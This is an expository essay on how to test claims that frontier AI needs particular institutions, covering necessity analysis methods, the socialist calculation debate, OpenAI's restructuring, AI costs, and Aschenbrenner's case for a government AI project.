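In an example with invented numbers, 95 of 100 AI organisations are private firms, and all eight that reach the frontier are firms.

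| Invented numbers | Reached the frontier | Did not reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 8 | 87 | 95 |
| Other organisations | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The claim that only firms can reach the frontier has a perfect consistency score of 8/8, or 1.0, but its relevance is only 5/92, or about 0.05. The pattern is what one would expect if being a firm made no difference, because eight organisations drawn at random from the 100 would all be firms about 65% of the time.

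Suppose instead that only 40 of the 100 were firms and that the successful eight were still all firms. Consistency stays at 1.0, but relevance rises to 60/92, or about 0.65, and the chance that eight picked at random would all be firms falls to about 1 in 2,400. The firms' success would then need explaining, though the reason might be their money rather than their legal form.

*Analysis of necessity* gives a real example, using data on whether democracy survived in 18 cases between the world wars. It survived in eight, all of which had both literacy and economic development, so both conditions have a consistency of 1.0. Development has a relevance of 0.8 and literacy only 0.5, because more of the failed democracies were literate than developed.

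A condition can have low relevance and still be necessary. Air is necessary for an ordinary fire, but a survey of places on Earth would give air very low relevance because nearly all of them have it. The chapter points out that its relevance rises if the survey also counts outer space, where there is neither air nor fire. This makes the measure easy to manipulate. If somebody adds 900 universities to the invented example, none of which ever tried to build a frontier model, relevance rises from 0.05 to 905/992, or 0.91, although nobody has learned anything about firms. The population should include only organisations that could have been exceptions, which in practice means those that made a serious attempt.

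Joining conditions with "or" can also make a claim of necessity hard to test. "Frontier AI needs a private firm or a state laboratory or a university" will be consistent with almost any data, just as "frontier AI needs some rules" is. According to the chapter, adding enough alternatives always produces a necessary condition, and a computer will list many such combinations that have no theoretical meaning.

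### Necessary condition analysis

Some claims are about amounts: a developer needs *enough* capital, or a regulator needs *enough* technical staff. Necessary condition analysis (NCA) handles these by drawing a graph, with the condition along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If the condition is necessary, the upper left corner should be empty, because no case combines a low level of the condition with a high level of the outcome. Researchers draw a "ceiling line" along the edge of the empty area and calculate:

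*effect size = empty area above the ceiling line / whole area of possible values*

Suppose that capital runs from 0 to 10 and a model's capability from 0 to 100, again with invented numbers. The ceiling line starts at a capability of 40 when capital is 0 and rises steadily to 100 when capital is 6. The empty corner above the line is a triangle with an area of ½ × 6 × 60 = 180, and the whole area is 10 × 100 = 1,000, so the effect size is 180 / 1,000 = 0.18. The line also shows the minimum capital needed for each level of capability. A capability of 70 needs capital of at least 3, and increasing capital beyond 6 does not raise the ceiling further.

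*NCA's mathematical backgrounds*, from an online guide to the method, explains that a condition necessary in this sense is necessary whatever the levels of other factors, so nothing else can compensate for its absence. The guide adds that researchers must state the domain in which they expect this to hold. An empty corner may not justify so strong a conclusion, since it may be empty only because there are too few cases.

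Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, tested this with simulated data in which two variables were only correlated. NCA still found an effect. It averaged 0.20 with 250 cases and fell to 0.17 with 10,000, because larger samples put more points in the corner. Increasing the number of possible answers on a questionnaire from four to seven roughly doubled the effect, from 0.08 to 0.165, with the same underlying relation. Feraco's criticism concerns psychology, where scales have no natural units. Money has natural units, but "capability" depends on which tests one chooses, and a study of frontier developers would have far fewer than 250 cases.

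### How little eight cases prove

Suppose that the eight frontier developers in the invented example were independent cases. How large a share of exceptions could there be among frontier developers in general without one having turned up yet? Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out the answer for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. If the true share of exceptions is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

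*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If all eight of eight frontier developers are firms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of exceptions is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. The evidence is therefore compatible with nearly a third of frontier developers being something other than firms. Lowering the bound below 5% would take 59 cases without an exception, and lowering it below 1% would take 299. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of confirming cases can establish that exceptions are impossible.

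Prior knowledge changes what one should conclude from the same cases. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared several standard ways of expressing complete ignorance. With ten cases and no events, these gave upper limits on the event's probability from almost zero to 24%. They recommend being open about what one already knows. Someone with good independent reasons to think that only firms can build frontier AI may therefore be confident after eight cases, but mostly because of those reasons.

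Even if the eight developers are all the frontier developers there have been, they are only a small sample of those that are possible, and a claim of necessity also covers developers who don't exist yet. Complete coverage does make the evidence stronger. *Missing data as data* points out that if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, this is much better evidence that burglary is rare than the same report from 10%. Similarly, a complete list of past developers settles whether an exception has already occurred, but the list is complete only if nobody has missed a secret military project.

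Real frontier developers are not independent cases either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and most laboratories build on a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many also compete for the same investors and depend on the same few chip manufacturers. When developers copy another's corporate form, the copies add little evidence that the form was necessary. If the eight counted as only two independent cases, the upper bound would rise from 31% to 78%.

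The test also depends on whether anyone has tried the alternatives. In the invented example, none of the five organisations that were not firms reached the frontier. If all five made serious attempts with as much money and talent as the firms had, their failure is some evidence for the claim of necessity. If they had a hundredth of the money, their failure may show only that frontier AI is expensive. If they never tried, their absence from the frontier is not evidence that they would have failed. A successful institution can prevent the attempts that would test whether it is necessary. Because the railroads had arrived, nobody dug most of the canals Fogel imagined, but this is no evidence that the canals would not have carried wheat.

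### Changing the assumptions of a model

When there are too few cases, researchers can build a model, remove the institution from it and see how the outcome changes. They should repeat this under different assumptions, which can matter a lot. In his work on railroads, Fogel assumed that businesses were already using the right amounts of labour, capital and materials. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) dropped that assumption and found that many counties were producing too little, perhaps partly because credit was expensive. The extra production that railroads encouraged was therefore worth more than it cost.

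Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the American population held at its actual size, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, on top of Fogel's 2.7% for transport costs. But many Americans were immigrants, who might not have come to a poorer country. When the model instead keeps workers as well off as they were and lets the population shrink, the loss is 27%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also find that Fogel's extra canals would have made up only a small part of the loss. Their results show that the substitute may have been much worse than Fogel thought, though not that growth was impossible without railroads.

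The same exercise can expose a hidden premise in an argument about AI. Let *K* be the cost of building a frontier model, *D* the amount that donors will give and *G* the amount that governments will pay. A developer can then manage without private investors if

*D + G ≥ K*

If *K* is $50 billion, *D* is $1 billion and *G* is zero, it needs investors (these numbers are invented too). If *G* is $60 billion, or if a technical advance cuts *K* to $500 million, it doesn't. In these terms, OpenAI's argument for ordinary shares assumes that *G* is zero. This model is far too simple to show that a government could build frontier AI, since it leaves out skill and speed. A more elaborate model would also leave things out, because it would include only the alternatives its builder thought of.

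### AI that nobody has built yet

Many claims of necessity are about future systems, so there are no cases to test them against yet. Evidence about today's models helps only as far as conditions stay the same. If a university built a frontier model this year, that would refute the claim that universities can't do so now, but not the claim that they won't be able to when models cost a hundred times as much.

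| Method | What it can settle | What it leaves open for future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | F was possible without I in a known case | Whether it will be possible with costlier or more dangerous models |
| Search for substitutes | Which of I's jobs something else already does | Whether an untried substitute would work, and be ready in time |
| Counterfactual about a case | What would probably have happened in that case | Everything that depends on events with no precedent |
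| Process tracing | Which past decisions depended on I | Whether later developers will go through the same steps |
| QCA | Whether known cases fit the claim, and how easily they could have contradicted it | New kinds of organisation |
| NCA | How much of I known cases had at each level of F | Levels of F higher than any so far |
| Varying assumptions | Which premises the claim depends on | Which premises will turn out to be true |

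Claims about catastrophe are even harder to test. The direct test of whether society can survive advanced AI without licences is to go without them, which nobody should want to try. Researchers have to rely instead on smaller accidents, experience with other dangerous technologies, and models. This evidence can't prove that licensing is strictly necessary, but it may still give good reasons to adopt it, because a government can sensibly guard against a disaster without proving that it would otherwise be certain.

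### A checklist

1. Write down C, F and I, including a time period, before looking at cases.
2. Look for F without I, and check that any exception really meets C.
3. List the jobs that I does, and look for something else that could do each one.
4. Say what would replace I, and how long people would have to build it.
5. Find the step where I is supposed to matter, and check whether that step could have happened without it.
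6. Count the cases that lacked I and made a serious attempt. If there are none, past success says little about necessity.
7. Ask how many of the cases are independent.
8. Change the assumptions about cost, speed and danger one at a time, and note which change makes I dispensable.

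## Does frontier AI need market prices to coordinate its inputs?

The chips, electricity and skilled labour that go into a frontier model all have other uses, and in a market economy prices largely determine how much of each goes to AI. Parsons thought that markets gather resources with less friction than requisitioning does. Economists from Vienna had already made a stronger claim, known as the economic calculation argument, that without markets nobody can work out which use of a resource is best. This argument concerns whole economies, so applying it to frontier AI requires extra premises.

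### Mises on choosing how to produce

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owned all the mines, machines and factories but let people trade consumer goods. He granted that its planners might know exactly what people wanted, and that they could decide without any arithmetic that they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. He argued that their difficulty would lie in choosing how to produce the goods.

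One of Mises's examples was a new railway, which would make some goods cheaper to carry but use up labour, iron, coal and machines to build. Engineers can list these quantities, but they cannot subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour. Market prices let them convert everything into money, and also reflect what other people would pay to use the same iron for something else. In the state Mises imagined, a single owner holds all the iron, so nobody buys or sells it and it has no price. The planners could still order the line, but they would rely on "vague estimates" and could not find out afterwards whether it had been worth building.

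*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) sets out the argument in three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production there is no market for them, without a market there are no prices that reflect their scarcity, and without such prices there is no rational calculation. The outcome F in this claim of necessity is the efficient use of resources across an economy, and Mises did not say that a planned economy could build nothing.

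Some socialists proposed using hours of labour instead of money as the common unit. Mises objected with an example. Suppose one hour's work yields one unit of a scarce raw material. Product P takes two units of the material and 8 further hours, while product Q takes one unit and 9 further hours. Both take 10 hours in total, so a planner who counted only hours would miss that P uses twice as much of the scarce material.

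Mises accepted that money has limits as a measure of value, since the accounts for a waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoils. He also accepted that an unchanging economy could in theory do without economic calculation, because planners could keep repeating what had worked, but frontier AI is far from static.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek asked how planners would get their information. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half-empty. Statistics lump these details together. In a market, people can act on what they know locally and learn the rest from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise, most of them without learning which happened.

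Hayek claimed less than people often suppose. He thought it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could reach the same solution. He wrote only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, especially people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge. He also thought that even an all-knowing planner would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it mattered elsewhere. But an economy may need such numbers without needing a market to produce them, which is the same gap Hempel found in the argument that a body must have a heart because its blood must be pumped.

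Later Austrian economists tried to close the gap by arguing that exchange creates some of the knowledge. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) explains that, on this view, firms discover efficient ways of producing things by responding to prices, so they have no such knowledge to report to a planner beforehand. Hayek only hinted at this in 1945 and made it clearer in later work. If this view is right, better data collection cannot replace markets, because without them some of the data would not exist.

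### Lange's reply

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone showed that planners could in principle find efficient prices by solving a system of equations. Hayek and the English economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error instead. The board would announce a price for each input and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. It would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. Many economists thought for decades that Lange had won the argument.

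In 1967, Lange wrote that computers had made his earlier answer even simpler, because a machine could solve the equations "in less than a second". He described the market as a computing device from before electronics. He admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected shops to keep selling consumer goods at market prices.

The Austrians replied that the hard part is discovering efficient methods of production, and that Lange's equations require somebody to know them already. The 1990 introduction to Mises's essay adds two practical objections from Hayek. He asked what would stop managers from cheating, and pointed out that inspectors would have to compare each manager's methods with others that nobody had tried.

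Historians of the debate disagree about whether Austrian economists retreated from claiming that planning was impossible to claiming only that the calculations would take too long. Don Lavoie, who wrote a book on the debate, denied that they had. The disagreement matters today because faster computers would shorten the calculations but would not supply knowledge that planners lack.

### Sharing out six batches of chips

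Suppose a country has six batches of AI chips to use for a month. A laboratory wants them to train a new model, a company wants them to run a chatbot, and a research institute wants them to design drugs. The table gives invented figures for the value of each additional batch to each user, in millions of dollars.

| Invented numbers | Training | Chatbot | Drug design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 10 | 9 | 7 |
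| Second batch | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Third batch | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the seller asks $3.5 million a batch. The users want seven batches between them, so the price goes up. At $4.5 million the chatbot company gives up its third batch, and demand equals supply. The laboratory gets three batches, the company two and the institute one. Their total value is 10 + 8 + 5 + 9 + 6 + 7 = $45 million, which is the most that six batches can produce. Each user knew its own column and the price, but no one had seen the whole table.

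A planner could reach the same result by picking the six largest numbers, but would need all nine in a common unit. Without the table, a planner who gave each user two batches would get a total of $43 million. Asking the users for their numbers is risky because they may exaggerate to get more chips. If the institute says its second batch is worth $6 million instead of $3 million, the planner will give it a batch taken from the laboratory, and the total will again fall to $43 million. In the market, the institute would have to pay $4.5 million for that batch, which is worth only $3 million to it.

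The values in the table also change. Suppose the laboratory's engineers find a better training method, so a third batch is now worth only $2 million to them. In the market, they buy one batch fewer, the price falls below $4 million and the chatbot company buys the spare. A planner has to learn of the discovery from the engineers, who will lose chips by reporting it. The planner must also find out about users who are not in the table, such as a weather service that would pay $8 million for a batch. A real planner would need similar tables for the electricity, the engineers and the factories that made the chips.

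Lange's planner would not need the table. The board would announce a price of $3.5 million, receive orders for seven batches and raise the price, just as the seller did. This works if users respond as they would when spending their own money. A planner who did have the table's nine numbers could calculate prices without a market. The *shadow price* of a resource is the amount by which one more unit would raise the total. Here, a seventh batch would go to the chatbot company and add $4 million, so the shadow price is $4 million.

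The market outcome is not necessarily the best one for society. The table records what users can pay, so if the institute is working on a disease that mainly affects poor people, $7 million may be far less than its work is worth.

A planner whose only goal is to train the largest possible model needs to know very little. The planner gives the laboratory all six batches without looking at the other two columns. The chatbot company and the institute lose batches that were worth $22 million to them. If each batch is worth no more to the laboratory than the one before, its three extra batches are worth at most $5 million each, so the country is at least $7 million worse off. The plan's figures don't show this loss.

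### Could AI do the planning?

In his foreword to Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev, formerly of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls a Soviet joke that a complete and consistent plan for the coming year would be ready in 30,000 years with the help of computers. In 2019 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott projected that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes.

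Dapprich and Greenwood, who report this figure, think that computing has reopened the debate. Planning software can pick out the efficient methods of production from many possible ones, which some Austrians had said it could not do. It also produces shadow prices, which local managers could use to look for improvements. But researchers have so far calculated plans only for small test economies. The plans in Dapprich's own model cover whole sectors rather than particular firms and places, and it remains unclear why managers would make the effort to look for improvements. An earlier proposal, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, takes the plan's targets as given. All this work speeds up the calculation but leaves others to supply the figures.

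Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the best case that AI could help to fill it in. Local knowledge used to stay in people's heads, and a head office could take in only so much of it. AI systems can turn experience into data that a firm can copy and send, and they can process far more at once. In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* similar local managers but can process the affairs of only *K* of them. Central ownership does better than local ownership if

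*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

Here *λ* is the number of times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the whole business, and *α* is the share of its ordinary productivity that the effort keeps if the manager works alone. With ten shops and an *α* of 0.5, meeting the condition requires a *λ* of about 8.1 if headquarters can process only two shops, but 1.6 is enough if AI lets it process all ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation can be worthwhile at lower values of *λ* too.

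Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence from firms. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies instructed each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office took over similar decisions once it could track every store's sales over a satellite link. But both companies bought their flour and lorries at market prices and could lose customers to rivals. The model explains why AI might lead to larger and more centralised firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not propose state planning. They also note that AI systems will create new situations for any planner to deal with.

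On the other side, a 2026 preprint, *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, argues that foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) cannot solve socialist planning because they learn patterns from data that markets produced. Without markets, the data would lack opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use, which the preprint holds "only competitive bidding reveals". In the chip example, a model could learn from old sales records that the laboratory used to buy a third batch at $4.5 million, but not that the engineers had since found a better method. If planners closed the market, the records would become less useful every month. The preprint adds that entrepreneurs discover possibilities nobody had listed, whereas a computer optimises among the listed ones.

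The preprint's statistics support this less well than its reasoning does. They cover 127 AI companies from 2022 to 2024 and show that dependence on a model provider and frequent changes of direction help predict which companies survived. All of them operated in markets, so the data cannot show how they would have fared under a plan. The preprint also presents the 2024 shortage of AI chips, and the surplus that followed, as an Austrian business cycle. A supporter of planning could use the same episode as an example of markets coordinating badly.

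Other critics of AI planning make weaker claims. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Lynne Kiesling argues that people must tell a machine what to care about, but says she has no strong theory of where the market should end and the state begin. Acemoglu (2023) calls AI socialism an interesting thought experiment and "only a superficial critique of Hayek". *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) says that Mises and Hayek never explained clearly enough why planning with AI would be impossible in principle, and suggests that entrepreneurs are the missing element.

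The preprint's argument is weakest in its step from bidding to markets. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described how researchers at Harvard bid for hours on a shared computer with an artificial currency, which was given in larger amounts to more important projects. The bids showed who wanted a given afternoon most, although none of the bidders owned the machine. Mises, by contrast, held that a state coal syndicate and a state iron syndicate cannot form a price between them unless each owns its means of production. A state could use a similar auction to share out AI chips among its laboratories, but this would only divide up an existing stock. Harvard's administrators still had to judge how much currency each project deserved, and they could not tell from the bids whether to spend money on a second computer or on something else.

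### From a whole economy to one technology

Even if Mises was right about whole economies, large organisations within a market economy still plan a great deal. Econlib quotes Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, who argue from Walmart's success that planning millions of products "works incredibly well". Mises had already considered this kind of example. He wrote that the departments of a big firm can keep separate accounts because the firm can look up market prices for everything they use. Walmart's planners, for example, know the price of a lorry because there is a market with other buyers.

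Mises made the same point about public enterprises, which he called a "socialistic oasis" in a society that still used monetary exchange. A city tramway could work out its costs and copy improvements from private companies. A state AI laboratory in a market economy could likewise get quotes for chips, compare buying them with renting them, and see what its engineers would earn elsewhere. Mises thought that public managers lacked the motive to do this well, but that is a separate argument about incentives. His argument about calculation supports the view that frontier AI needs markets around it, but not that anyone must develop AI for the market.

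Prices are also a less reliable guide in this industry than in the tin trade. For years a single Dutch company, ASML, has been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A monopolist's price reflects its bargaining power as well as scarcity, and Hayek himself described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. Lange pointed out that current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. A developer that orders a million chips may push up their price this year and, by encouraging new factories, lower it a few years later. Private investors and state planners both have to forecast these effects because they can't work them out from current prices alone.

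### The Soviet bomb and space programmes

The Soviet Union is a harder test because it had abolished the market for capital goods. The state owned almost all industry, and officials set industrial prices. Yet the country tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. It also launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961.

The Soviet bomb followed the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists knew about from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A report published by the American government in 1945 also indicated which methods of making the material worked. Copying seems to have saved Soviet designers time rather than made up for a lack of ability, because they had a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951. The rocket engineers began by copying the German V-2, but they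 designed the rocket that launched the satellite themselves, and they had no earlier satellite to copy.

Both programmes worked like the planner who gives all six batches to one user. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former chief of secret police, ran the bomb project and could take people and materials from almost anywhere. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in uranium mining. Prisoners built many of the sites. The plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from.

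Nobody can say exactly what the programmes cost, as Mises would have predicted. Officials set the prices, so a sum in roubles doesn't show what the country gave up. In 1976 the CIA nearly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output going to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had underestimated the cost of making weapons. According to Maltsev's foreword, official Soviet statistics showed that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state's shops. Weapons and rockets were only one cause of such shortages.

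The race to the Moon is weak evidence that large projects need market prices to coordinate their inputs. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its flights between 1969 and 1972, while the American one succeeded. But the Soviet project started later, had less money and suffered from feuds between its designers. Apollo was also a government programme, although it bought from thousands of private firms.

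None of this strictly refutes Mises. His 1922 book *Socialism* assumes a socialist community with no outside economic relations, whereas Soviet planners could buy foreign machines, study foreign designs and look at foreign prices. Under that assumption, no single country's success could be a counterexample while markets existed elsewhere. Soviet shortages still support his argument, because they occurred despite this outside help. But a planned economy building frontier AI today would have the same help, so a claim about that case has to allow for markets abroad. The Soviet launch of the first satellite shows that a planned economy with markets abroad can reach a technological frontier before anyone else, though at a cost it cannot measure.

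Planning would be harder for frontier AI than for a bomb or a satellite. A bomb has one customer, who can easily tell whether it works, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of possible uses. Much of the knowledge about which uses are worthwhile is scattered among the people who might use the model. A planned economy could therefore train a frontier model successfully but use it badly.

The Soviet computer industry may be a closer comparison. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 machines instead of relying on its own designs, and its computers stayed years behind, partly because of Western export controls and poor components. Officials could give one rocket priority for everything it needed, but computers and chips depend on very pure chemicals, precise instruments and reliable parts from many other industries, and planners could not give all those industries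 priority at once.

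## Must private firms build frontier AI, or must the state?

Even if frontier AI needs market prices around it, the question of who should own the laboratories remains open. Some people argue that only profit-seeking firms can raise enough money to build frontier AI, while others argue that only a government project can handle the resulting technology. Both arguments start from the facts that frontier AI is enormously expensive and that armies will want it.

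### OpenAI's case for investors

OpenAI's leaders have argued for private investment since 2019, sometimes with regret. In *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP, an OpenAI speaker says it would in a sense be "preferable" for the company to stay a nonprofit until it has completed its mission. He says the obstacle is the cost of data centres, and that AI start-ups pay most of the money they raise to cloud providers.

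OpenAI first tried a compromise. When it created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it wrote that it wanted to raise more capital while still serving its mission, and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance". It therefore invented the "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

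Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019) reports that Altman told a conference later that year that OpenAI would "probably" need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. The magazine compared this with United Way, a charity that raises $4.6 billion a year. But in 2006 Warren Buffett had pledged shares worth about $31 billion to the Gates Foundation, roughly three times OpenAI's 2019 estimate of the cost of building AGI. Philanthropy could therefore have covered that estimate. OpenAI's difficulty was that nobody had offered it such a gift. Even Elon Musk, its best-known donor, had given less than a third of its cash donations.

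OpenAI built GPT-4 and ChatGPT as a capped-profit company, which means a developer could reach the frontier without selling ordinary shares, at least until about 2023. But OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show investors its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, so it built its first product.

### What the investors accepted

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to replace the cap with ordinary shares and to let a new public benefit corporation "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would keep a large shareholding and use it for charitable work. Investors had pressed for the change. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. OpenAI's "need" for a new structure therefore came partly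 from a contract term it had agreed to.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman still wanted to drop the cap, which he wrote had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". By 2025 there were several, and an investor who disliked OpenAI's terms could buy ordinary shares in a rival. OpenAI needed a lot of money to pay for computers, and competition for investors explains why it had to raise that money on these terms.

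OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out who owns what. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former staff the remaining 47%. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Two months later SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*

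The 2024 proposal included demands for ordinary shares and an end to the nonprofit's control. Investors got the shares and put in their money even though the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI therefore did not have to end that control to raise tens of billions of dollars.

How much the investors conceded depends on how much control the Foundation really has. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Critics of the restructuring write in Not For Private Gain's *November Update* that the nonprofit can also halt the release of a model, but they warn that the legal terms may matter less than how OpenAI applies them. All but one of the Foundation's directors at the time also joined the company's board, so most of the people who would halt a release also run the business. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's change of course (Tabios,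 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### What frontier AI costs

A single training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected later runs to cost tens of billions, and thought the data centre for the largest feasible run of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

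Data centres also run experiments and serve customers, and firms are already spending on that scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Some of this spending is not for AI.

Newer companies have raised large sums too. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That was about eight times OpenAI's 2019 estimate of the cost of AGI. SpaceX's share sale in June had raised $75 billion. The next largest sales, by SK Hynix and Saudi Aramco, raised about $26 billion each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

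Famous government projects cost less than this. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at roughly $36 billion in today's money. That is less than half of what Anthropic raised in one sale. The whole Apollo programme cost $25.8 billion at the time, or $298.2 billion in 2024 dollars, according to figures Dreier compiled. The five technology firms spent more than that in 2025 alone.

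Private investors can pay for frontier AI, but this doesn't show that governments cannot. Adjusting only for inflation makes the Manhattan Project and Apollo look less ambitious than they were, because the American economy was much smaller then. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's most expensive year at about $42 billion in today's money. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) instead calculated what the same share of the economy would be worth now. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American output at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today. NASA, which also had other programmes, took 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equal to about $244 billion a year, which is enough to match three share sales the size of Anthropic's annually.

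The claim that only firms can raise the money is therefore false for the United States, which already spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. It is closer to the truth for small countries such as Switzerland, where 0.8% of output would be about $8 billion.

Berg and Ho also estimate that if the American government spent $244 billion a year for three years, it could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. The computers would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. But Berg and Ho found that American companies were already on course to spend a similar amount on chips, so a national project would mostly bring together machines that several firms would have bought separately. They estimate that this pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year. The state's power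 to make rival firms share their computers therefore matters more here than its money.

Both private and public funding can run out. Wachter and Wachter warn that the technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth might slow. Government funding depends on political support rather than profits, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

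### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the American state will take charge for reasons that have little to do with money. He made the case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument has six premises:

1. By about 2030 there will be superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
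2. A private company cannot stop a determined foreign state from stealing it.
3. No chief executive or nonprofit board should command such a weapon, and only the government has a tested chain of command.
4. Competing companies will neglect safety, and regulation is too slow for a period when the situation changes every week.
5. Only a government can lead an alliance of democracies and stop hostile states from building superintelligence of their own.
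6. Officials will recognise all this as the danger gets closer, and will act suddenly, as they did when Covid spread in March 2020.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, a forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028. But he also calls the project "the necessary, indeed the only plausible, response". The forecast could come true even if a milder response would have worked.

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is almost enough on its own to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's investigation, supports him on the danger, concluding that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation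 RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. He expected companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top two levels.

All this is good evidence that AI companies need the state's help with security, but it doesn't show that the state must own or run them. Lockheed Martin, for example, builds secret aircraft on its own premises with staff the government has vetted.

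The argument about command is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner points out that special arrangements for governing AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. By contrast, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have been checks on government power for centuries.

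But Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that a chief executive who wanted to seize power would not need the cooperation of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president in charge of the project. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons relies on officers who could refuse orders, and there would be fewer of them if AI did the work, as he forecasts.

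On safety, merging the American laboratories would end the race between them, but he also wants the merged project to beat China, so some pressure to cut corners would remain. He admits he is not confident the government would be competent. As for the alliance, only governments can sign treaties, but they need not make the product a treaty covers. The United States, for example, has aviation treaties and lets Boeing build the airliners.

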